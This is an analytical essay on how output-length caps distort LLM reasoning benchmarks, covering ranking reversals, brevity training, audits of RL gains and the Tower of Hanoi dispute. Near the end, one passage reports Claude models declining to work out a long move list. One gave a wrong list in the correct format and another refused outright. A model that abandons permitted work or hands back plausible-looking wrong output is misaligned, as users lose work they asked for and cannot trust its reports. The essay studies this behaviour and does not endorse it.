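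If the curve is flat, the next step is to check whether the model used the extra tokens. Suppose a cap of 32,000 tokens cut off a fifth of the responses, and most of those finish with wrong answers under a cap of 64,000. The model then used the extra tokens, but they did not help. If instead nearly every response had already ended by 32,000, the score at 64,000 would be the same whatever the model's ability. In that case, the flat curve shows only that the model doesn't use more tokens on its own.

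On HealthBench, no attempt without feedback used up its 10 million tokens, because the models settled on an answer and kept repeating it. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of successes rose from 50% to 78%. An ordinary user would not get 78%, because somebody would have to recognise the best answer. The increase does show that the flat curve was not the limit of what the models could produce.

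If the score stops rising as the cap increases, the evaluator should try to make the model work longer before treating that score as its ability with ample tokens. This can be done with the model's highest effort setting, an instruction to check and continue, or several fresh attempts. If the score stays flat, it is a fair measure of ability under the methods tried. If nobody has tried these methods, the score only applies to that configuration at the response lengths it produced. If the largest cap still cuts off many responses that aren't stuck in loops, the score is a lower bound even where the curve has flattened, because doubling the cap again may let those responses finish.

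Establishing flatness also requires enough data. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, a single late success adds 0.2 points and leaves $g$ at 0.7, while two raise it to 1.3, which is above the threshold. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, or 60 attempts per model in each condition. If none of the 60 succeeded in the last doubling, the true rate of late successes could still be as high as 5%, which would make $g$ about 17.

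## Comparing models and training methods under one cap

A cap that makes one model's score a lower bound on its ability may barely affect another model's score. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on the cap, and so can any gain from training a model to write less.

### Rankings that change with the cap

Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four open-weight models on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, the 500 of MATH-500 and the 198 of GPQA Diamond. They ran every question under seven output caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.3 70B write ordinary step-by-step solutions, while GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen-3 32B reason before they answer. The table shows the two best models at four of the caps, with truncated responses counted as wrong. The last column gives the result of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one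 of the two models got right.

| Benchmark | Cap | Leader | Second | Clear lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | No |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
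| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 13.5% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
| GPQA | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | No |
| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes (p < 0.05) |
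| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

Qwen-3 32B moved the most as the cap rose. On GSM8K, it scored 7.7% at 256 tokens, 55 points behind LLaMA-3.3 70B, but at 4,096 tokens it was 14 points ahead.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson report significant reversals on all three benchmarks. A reversal requires two clear leads in opposite directions, and only GSM8K has both at the significance level they claim (p < 0.01). On MATH-500, GPT-OSS catches up by 4,096 tokens, but its lead there could be due to chance. On GPQA, the smallest model leads at 512 tokens with 21.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The ranking at that cap mostly reflects which model finishes. Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off 59.7% of Qwen's GPQA responses, compared with 0.5% of LLaMA-3.3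 70B's.

Under a small cap, the models also succeed on different questions. Always picking the right model for each GSM8K question would beat the best single model by 16.9 points at 256 tokens, but by only 3.5 at 4,096. Guedes de Souza and Panisson trained a program to pick the model from the question's text and the cap. Including the cap raised the score by 1.6 to 5.7 points when the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. It lowered the score by 1.2 points when the program was trained on the two maths benchmarks and then chose models for GPQA. A cap's effect on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

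### Questions that every model finished

A common-question comparison keeps only the questions that all the models finished, so unlike finished-only accuracy, it scores every model on the same questions. On GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, this left 1,264 questions, and GPT-OSS still led with 95.9% to Qwen's 93.2%. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS led on all questions with about 71%, but Qwen led on the common ones with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS led on all questions because it finished more often, not because it reasoned better.

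Scores on the common questions can't show which model is more capable, because which questions remain depends largely on the slowest model. If that model's wrong attempts run longer than its right ones, the cap removes mostly its failures and leaves in the other models' failures. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence of this pattern. Across six maths benchmarks, longer responses were more often wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens, even when they were complete.

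Suppose two models would each solve 80 of 100 questions with ample tokens. The fast one always finishes. The slow one finishes 90% of the attempts that would be right and 30% of those that would be wrong, so it returns 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones. If the two models fail on unrelated questions, the scores are:

| Questions compared | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, truncated responses wrong | 80% | 72% |
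| The 78 that both finished | 80% | 92% |
| All 100, ample tokens | 80% | 80% |

If the models fail on exactly the same questions, the fast one also gets 92% of the 78, and the false lead disappears. Real models are somewhere in between. The MATH-500 result follows the same pattern as this example, so it is compatible with equal ability and with a real lead for either model, and only a run with a higher cap could distinguish these possibilities.

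The GPQA result is more convincing because any such bias would have favoured Qwen. Only 71 of the 198 questions had finished answers from all four models, and GPT-OSS still led Qwen on them by 85.9% to 64.8%. But those 71 were easy. GPT-OSS got 61 of them right and only 40 of the other 127, so the comparison is weak evidence about the hard questions.

Comparing models on a shared set of questions is more useful when the sets they were scored on differ for reasons unrelated to output length. In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a study of methods that call a model several times per question, two models attempted only a 500-question part of Humanity's Last Exam that was easier than the whole. Restricting the comparison to the 305 questions resolved in every run changed the ranking.

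### Answers that got worse under a larger cap

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also looked for questions that a model got right under one cap and wrong under a larger one. For LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA, these made up 25.8% of questions, or 19.1% after every truncated run was removed. Removing truncated runs lowered the share from 11.7% to 3.3% for Qwen on GSM8K, but only from 10.6% to 10.3% for LLaMA-3.3 70B on MATH-500. Between 86% and 94% of the affected questions showed this pattern in only one model. The researchers call this pattern overthinking, meaning that extra tokens lead a model away from a correct answer.

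Their design makes overthinking a doubtful explanation. The prompts did not mention the cap, and the software always chose the most likely next token, so a response that finished before reaching one cap should be the same under a larger one. If the answer changed, something other than the cap probably caused it.

Differences between servers are a likely cause. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three companies' servers, accounted for 712 of the 1,193 cases in which both responses had finished. LLaMA-3.3 70B ran with only one company and still accounted for 297, so switching companies can't be the whole explanation. However, results can also vary between one company's machines, and Verma's reruns showed that a software change can easily alter responses. Random variation would also explain why the affected questions differ from model to model. To attribute the losses to the cap, the study would need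 to repeat a run with the cap unchanged, as Chakma and colleagues did.

The study lists 550 distinct GSM8K questions for LLaMA-3 8B, or 42% of the benchmark, but the highest share it reports anywhere is 25.8%. The 550 probably counts pairs of caps, so it includes some questions several times.

### How training can teach brevity

A cap can distort comparisons between two versions of one model in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually cap the length of these attempts too.

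Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four finish with the right answer and score 1, and four hit the cap and score 0. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, here 0.5, so training makes the finished attempts more likely and the truncated ones less likely, even if all four truncated attempts would have reached the right answer without the cap. Over many problems, the model learns to write less.

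*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) groups truncation during training with explicit rewards for short answers. Before such training, one small DeepSeek model kept rechecking its work when asked for 1 + 1; afterwards, it answered directly. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning often shortens responses even without an explicit length penalty, especially early in training, while accuracy holds steady or improves.

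Some developers leave truncated attempts out of the training update instead of scoring them as failures. ByteDance proposed this as part of its DAPO method. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the practitioner kalomaze objects that leaving these attempts out does nothing to discourage the model from running long, though users will still impose a limit. It may also harm performance on hard problems, which tend to need long attempts. Kalomaze suspects this happened in an open project where training rewards rose while test scores fell, but concedes that too many other things varied to prove it.

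Two versions of a model can therefore differ in length because of a choice about how to treat truncated attempts, and this difference can have a large effect on their scores under a cap. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 62.4% on several benchmarks with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, but 31.9% with a cap of 2,048. Versions trained for brevity used about 2,000 tokens and stayed within 1.4 points of the 62.4%. They look about 30 points better than the original under the smaller cap, but no better under the larger one.

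This comparison appears to set the trained versions' average length against a hard limit for the original. If so, some of the trained versions' responses would exceed 2,048 tokens, and their lead would be smaller under an identical cap. The original's score of 31.9% is also odd, since 93.3% of its responses hit the cap. Most of its marks presumably came from truncated responses that already contained a readable answer.

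### Splitting a gain into finishing and accuracy

Suppose that training raises the share of finished responses from 60% to 85%, while accuracy on finished responses falls from 70% to 65%. If truncated responses score zero, the benchmark score rises from 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%, to 0.85 × 0.65, or 55%. With $F$ for the share finished, $c$ for the accuracy of finished responses, and subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, the change in the score $S$ is:

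$$S_1 - S_0 = (F_1 - F_0)\,\frac{c_0 + c_1}{2} + (c_1 - c_0)\,\frac{F_0 + F_1}{2}$$

The first term is 0.25 × 0.675, so finishing more responses adds 17 points. The second is −0.05 × 0.725, so lower accuracy subtracts 4. The model's score rose 13 points even though it became less accurate on the responses it finished.

The split is arithmetic and does not identify causes. The weights are a convention, and using the old accuracy and the new completion rate instead of averages gives 17.5 and −4.3. More seriously, the two groups of finished responses cover different questions. The 25 questions the model newly finishes are probably harder than the 60 it finished before. If it still gets 42 of the old 60 right and adds 13 of the new 25, its finished-only accuracy falls to 65%, although it has lost no correct answers.

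The 17 points are equally ambiguous. A model may finish sooner because it has learned a quicker route to the solution, because it has stopped rechecking its work, or because it guesses earlier. The formula also omits how the original model would perform with a higher cap. If a higher cap turned a third of its 40 truncated responses into correct answers, it would match the trained model's 55%. Running both versions with a cap that truncates neither would show whether the gain remains. If it disappears, the training taught the model to be brief, which still helps a user with a small budget.

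Methods that call a model several times need the same check. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* reports that the gain from its best method rose with the baseline's truncation rate across 14 test settings, with a correlation of 0.72. Qwen3.6-plus, which was never truncated, gained only 0.7 to 5.7 points. Forcing an answer might provide much of the benefit with one extra call that takes little compute.

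### What the 2025 audits found

Several audits in 2025 examined claims about reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the output cap for DeepScaleR-1.5B, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the OpenRS models, OpenThinker-7B and S1.1-7B. They tested the models on MATH-500 and two American contests, AIME and AMC. Lower caps reduced accuracy, particularly on problems that need long solutions, and the size of the loss depended on both the model and the benchmark. They present the results as curves and recommend a large cap, but do not estimate how much of any published gain came from a small cap.

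They also measured other influences on the score:

| What they varied | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points on the small benchmarks |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits how many likely tokens the software considers | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |

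Instruction-tuned models also did worse without the prompt format they had learned. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models. They used ten seeds on the small benchmarks, tuned the settings, and capped most models' output at 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Open-RS3, a version with further reinforcement learning, scored 29.7%, and DeepScaleR scored 37.0%. Of the versions built on that small model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did help models that started with less training. Oat-Zero's method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, though ordinary instruction training had raised the same model to 82.9%.

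In a position paper, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument against unequal budgets, by which they mainly mean differences in the number of attempts per question and the sampling settings. Giving a trained model several attempts and its baseline only one, for example, credits the training with gains that come from the extra attempts. When they retested published models under one procedure, Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, down from the reported 46.7%, but one Nemotron model scored 6.4 points higher on AMC than its developers had reported.

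The cap can't explain the result for Open-RS3, at least in the first audit, because the original test and the retest both allowed 32,768 tokens. Chance and sampling settings are more plausible explanations. Some published caps were much smaller, such as 3,000 tokens for Oat-Zero and 3,072 for LIMR, but both models were trained from the Qwen2.5-Math family, for which Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed only 4,096. Separating how much of DeepScaleR's 8-point gain came from finishing more answers and how much from greater accuracy would require the truncation rates of both models.

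Tu and colleagues describe another gain that resembles the effect of finishing more often. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces left 76. On the questions that every model compared at that size attempted, the two scored 17.4% and 17.5%, so the trained version could score higher overall just by attempting more. With DeepSeek's own pair of models, however, accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

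Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that popular papers understated how good their models were before training. In several of the seven papers they examined, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. It put the model's score before training at about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Around 15 points of either gain might therefore have been available without any training.

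Chandak and colleagues list unequal output caps among the possible causes, alongside prompts, answer formats, answer extraction and temperature, but give no separate figure for caps. A second-hand summary, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, attributes the suspected errors in individual papers mostly to temperature, format and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

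The audit also has a weakness, because it compared published numbers without retesting the trained models. A better test might raise the trained model's score as much as the original model's, in which case the reported gain would be right even though both scores were too low. The audit therefore shows that the papers' evidence is insufficient, not that the training did nothing.

Scoring the same responses twice separates answer format from ability more directly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares a strict score, which depends on the required answer tags, with a lenient one. Formatting changed first, and about 86% of the change in the model's internal features was complete within 50 training steps. When training continued for 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain.

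### Several questions under one limit

All these comparisons give each question its own cap, unlike an exam. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) put several questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer them one by one. Reasoning models had about 32,000 output tokens for the whole set, a limit the prompt did not mention. Each question appeared once in every position. Across seven benchmarks, the 34 models handled sets of easy problems well but sets of hard ones much less well. DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2024 fell from 81.7% to 52.5% when it faced two to five problems at a time.

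Training for brevity made a large difference on MATH-500:

| Model | One question | Nine questions at once |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.4% | 22.4% |
| L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, trained for brevity | 83.4% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 49.4% |
| Efficient-R1-7B, trained for brevity | 88.2% | 66.0% |

The two small models tie on single questions but are 45 points apart when given nine at once, and the ranking of the two larger models reverses. The long-winded models probably didn't fall behind because they ran out of tokens. When Pan and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, the 7B DeepSeek model's average over the multi-question MATH-500 tests went from 66.8% to 65.8%, and a 32B model's from 89.0% to 89.7%.

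Other failures explain more of the loss. DeepSeek-R1 often answered the first question and omitted others even though it had tokens left. In Light-R1-7B, a smaller model, repetition and truncation together made up 48.9% of the errors on AIME, and a response that keeps repeating itself will reach any cap. Extracting several answers from one response also caused some of the loss. Using a language model to extract them raised the 7B DeepSeek model's MATH-500 average by nearly 4 points.

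Models did better on early questions than on late ones, and better when the easy questions came first. The best-scoring models tended to use fewer tokens on the first question when others followed it.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, came closer to a timed exam by telling the model the token budget for the whole exam and the points each question was worth. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 and 20 maths problems, stopped the reasoning when the budget ran out, and then asked for all the answers in a separate step. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and tended to spend fewer tokens on later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens spent on it was −0.17 with 5 questions and −0.48 with 20. Point values had almost no influence. When asked to plan, the models spread their tokens over more questions but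 did not favour those worth more points.

When given 20 questions, the five models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves did no identifiable reasoning on 51% of them. Those questions are close to true not-reached items, so exam statistics that fail when each question has its own cap become usable again. Swineford's rule requires test takers to reach 75% of the items, and these models fell far short. The separate answering step still lets a model guess at a question it never worked on, as students do in the last minute of an exam.

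*R³-Bench* (2026) also states a shared token budget, but its prompt states that partial submissions are allowed, missing answers score zero and the model should not invent answers just to complete the set. A model that follows these instructions leaves blanks where another would guess, so evaluators should compare the number of questions attempted as well as total scores.

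## Auditing a published claim: the dispute over puzzles and reasoning collapse

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. Critics replied that the models had run out of tokens, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. A reader can check much of this with simple arithmetic, using the number of tokens a correct answer needs, the length of the responses, and the position of the first mistake.

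### Four puzzles that an evaluator can enlarge

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that get harder while the rules stay the same, and a program checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
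| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack $n$ blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, and, for some comparisons, a smaller DeepSeek model and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times. An attempt was correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

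The results fell into three regimes. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect at 5 disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. They collapsed at 24 moves in Checker Jumping and at 11 in River Crossing.

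The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, then shortened near the point of collapse, although most responses were still well below the output limit. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Giving the models the solution algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental scaling limit, and that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They later published the study at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

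An audit should start by checking which responses counted as attempts. The researchers removed responses that did not follow the requested format. A response cut off at the cap has no complete move list, so the filter may have dropped it. If so, the published figures measure accuracy only on finished responses. DeepSeek-R1's reported accuracies of 18.2% on 8 disks and 44.1% on 4 blocks are not possible with 25 attempts, so the filter or some other step changed the number of responses.

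### The reply and its errors

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the design of the test had produced the collapse. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the text and was listed as first author until the preprint server's rules forced Lawsen to remove it. The reply made three objections:

- Long Tower of Hanoi solutions exceed the output limit.
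- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people.
- Models that fail to list the moves for 15 disks can write a short program that prints them.

The first version supported the token objection with a calculation that was wrong. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far after every move. For $M$ moves at 10 tokens each, that takes:

$$T = 10 \times \frac{M(M+1)}{2}$$

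With 7 disks, $M$ is 127 and the total is 81,280 tokens, which is over the limit and would explain a collapse at that size. With 8 disks, the total is 326,400. But DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, so it can't have been writing the list that way. The text also gave 5 tokens per move, while the formula used 10.

Lawsen corrected this in a revision after readers pointed out that models usually write the move list once, at the end, so the tokens needed grow in proportion to the number of moves. In the revision, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models choose to stop. Lawsen says that a human reader had suggested the faulty assumption and that Claude's draft had used proportional growth.

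In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), METR researcher Lawrence Chan also objects that the reply's first version assigned Blocks World and River Crossing to classes of very hard computational problems without giving a source, and that it plainly misclassified Blocks World. The reply also describes its program test as a test of "the same models", but only one of the four it names, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study. It reports "very high accuracy" without a figure, and says there were too few trials for a firm result.

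Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke, though its objections could still be right. Lawsen recalled hearing from a researcher that reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about this quality: "That's when I realised I'd messed up" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The Decoder reports that Lawsen found the paper's spread "kind of scary". In November, Shin (2025) corrected a journal club's write-up that had treated the reply as research by Anthropic staff. Shin added that the satire worked because many researchers shared the concerns it raised about the method. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the joke as a reason to dismiss the rebuttal. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus wrote that Apple's findings still looked basically correct.

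### How many disks fit under the cap

A move in the requested format is a bracketed list of three numbers, such as [1, 0, 2]. Lawsen measured about 10 tokens per move with OpenAI's tokenizer. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated 8. At 10 tokens, the final list needs:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
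| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

So 12 disks is the largest puzzle whose solution fits. Even at 8 tokens per move, 13 disks need 65,528 tokens, which is slightly too many.

Reasoning counts toward the same cap, so the largest puzzle that fits is slightly smaller. At 12 disks, the move list leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning. Apple's prompt told the models to include the complete move list whenever they explored a solution. A model that wrote the list once while reasoning and again as its answer would need 81,900 tokens for 12 disks, but only 40,940 for 11. At 8 disks, it could write the list 25 times before reaching the cap.

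The cap therefore makes failure certain from 13 disks, may cause it at 12, and is a poor explanation at 8 or 10. Khan and colleagues also calculated a ceiling of about 13 disks, but they wrongly stated that it matched the sizes at which the models Apple tested failed. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. The cap explains even less in the other puzzles, because an 11-move river crossing takes only a few hundred tokens to write.

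### What each explanation predicts

The cap is one of three explanations for the failures in Tower of Hanoi. Small errors may also add up over a long solution, or the model may stop trying. Each would leave different evidence in the responses:

| Explanation | Length of response | Stop reason | First wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap cut it off | 64,000 tokens | "length" | None before the text breaks off |
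| Errors added up | Keeps growing with the puzzle | Ended by itself | At much the same typical position in every long puzzle |
| The model gave up | Shorter than a worked solution needs | Ended by itself | Early, or the list is correct but stops short |

The Apple paper doesn't report stop reasons, which would have settled the question about the cap directly, but it does report response lengths and first wrong moves. Most responses were well below the limit. With 8 disks, the first wrong move out of 255 typically came around move 40 according to one passage and move 50 according to another. With 10 disks, it came around move 100 out of 1,023. A model that has made a mistake by move 100 has already failed, however many tokens it has left, so this evidence rules out the cap as the main cause of failure at those sizes.

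### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it makes $m$ correct moves in a row with probability $p^m$. Khan and colleagues point out that Apple did not compare its results with this baseline. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would still solve the 10-disk puzzle in 36% of attempts and the 12-disk puzzle in under 2%. That accuracy is too high to match the observed collapse, which would need accuracy closer to 99.3%.

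A constant error rate has problems of its own. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. They found that independent errors fit the results poorly. In their explanation, small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. When the total crosses a threshold, the model produces a wrong token. Because these inaccuracies are correlated, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, it simplifies to:

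$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the task, which we can measure in moves. For the last column below, we set $r$ so that the formula agrees with the 99.3% column at 8 disks.

| Disks | 99.9% per move | 99.3% per move | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 88% | 41% | 52% |
| 8 | 77% | 17% | 17% |
| 9 | 60% | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.1% | 1% |

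The models Apple tested were nearly perfect at 5 disks, got more than half of their attempts right on some Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves, and were near zero by 9 disks. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% at 8 disks is close to the values in both of the last two columns, but only the correlated column also fits the results at 5 disks. The match is loose, since the observations come from several models and $q$ was chosen for simplicity. Raju and Netrapalli also report tasks on which their formula deviates from the data, and one on which it fails completely. Still, accuracy can drop suddenly from near-perfect to almost zero without a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

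Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random token choice as a source of such errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes that randomness, and its accuracy collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. But Tower of Hanoi has only one standard puzzle of each size. Repeated attempts at it should be nearly identical at temperature zero, so a single wrong move can take the accuracy from 100% to 0%. The experiment shows that the model can fail without randomness, but errors in its own computation could still add up.

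A constant error rate is harder to reconcile with where the mistakes occur, because it would put the typical first mistake at about the same move in 10-disk and 12-disk puzzles. Apple reports that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. *LEAD* (2026), which tests Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping without tools, finds that errors cluster on a few hard steps. This could explain why first mistakes occur at different points in different puzzles, but not why Claude's reasoning also became shorter.

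A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and identifies it as a significant cause of failure in long tasks. It could explain why a model's reasoning gets worse after its first error, but not why that error occurred.

If errors are the obstacle, catching them should make long solutions possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combines several error-control methods to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. An unaided model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have essentially no chance of doing this. The result comes from a whole system rather than one model answering once, but it shows that language models can carry out very long procedures when something corrects their errors.

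### Giving up before the limit

The best evidence that models stopped trying to solve the puzzles comes from their responses. When Chan reran Apple's Tower of Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model stopped working out the moves when there were 9 or more disks. It wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong move list in the required format. In the Claude app, the newer Opus 4 often refused to attempt the list.

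This matches two of Apple's findings that accumulating errors don't explain: the shorter reasoning on large puzzles and the early mistakes at 12 disks. It also fits a third finding, that above 8 disks the non-reasoning models sometimes got further than the reasoning ones before their first mistake. That is less surprising if the reasoning models had stopped reasoning about the moves.

The format check and a count of stop reasons would both miss this behaviour, because Claude's list was in the right format and the response ended on its own. A list that stops short is easier to recognise. Lawsen cites a replication posted on Twitter in which a model broke off a list "to avoid making this too long". If the moves up to that point are legal, a simulator can classify the response as incomplete instead of wrong.

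It is less certain why models would give up. Zvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes Kevin Bryan's argument that training teaches models to economise. Someone given five minutes for an hour's work would offer an approximation or a rule of thumb, and in Bryan's view developers train reasoning models to do the same. Chan suggests a related cause, that training rewards solving maths problems and writing code but rarely rewards carrying out hundreds of steps by hand. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. The behaviour resembles that of the exam takers in Much and colleagues' model, who quit when progress slows, except that Claude had made little progress when it announced its decision.

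Giving up doesn't explain everything either, since Chan saw it only from 9 disks, while accuracy was already falling at 7 and 8. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the main reason to abbreviate by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position of the disks before each request. No reply had to be long, yet the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, problems began at 4 disks. The copies mostly made legal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

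Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the puzzle rather than in the length of the output. Their experiment is good evidence against the cap as the explanation, but it doesn't separate difficulty from accumulating error, because dividing a solution into short requests leaves the number of moves the same. The task is also slightly different, since the model has to work out its progress from the positions of the disks. With ten attempts per size, even ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

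### River crossings with no solution

The reply's objection to River Crossing was correct. The puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs if the boat holds two people, at most five if it holds three, and any number if it holds four. Apple's paper describes using a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so all puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. An evaluator could have found this by running an ordinary search program on each puzzle before giving it to a model.

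Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in their revision. They explained that a boat for four changes the structure of the puzzle, and that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. That defence is sound for the models they tested. Claude typically made its first mistake at move 4 of 11, which also answers the suggestion that length caused the failures.

Not every reasoning model failed this way, however. Using only solvable puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved those with a two-person boat. With a four-person boat, it solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs, which take about 200 moves. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. A small river crossing can require more search than Tower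 of Hanoi, whose long solution follows a simple rule.

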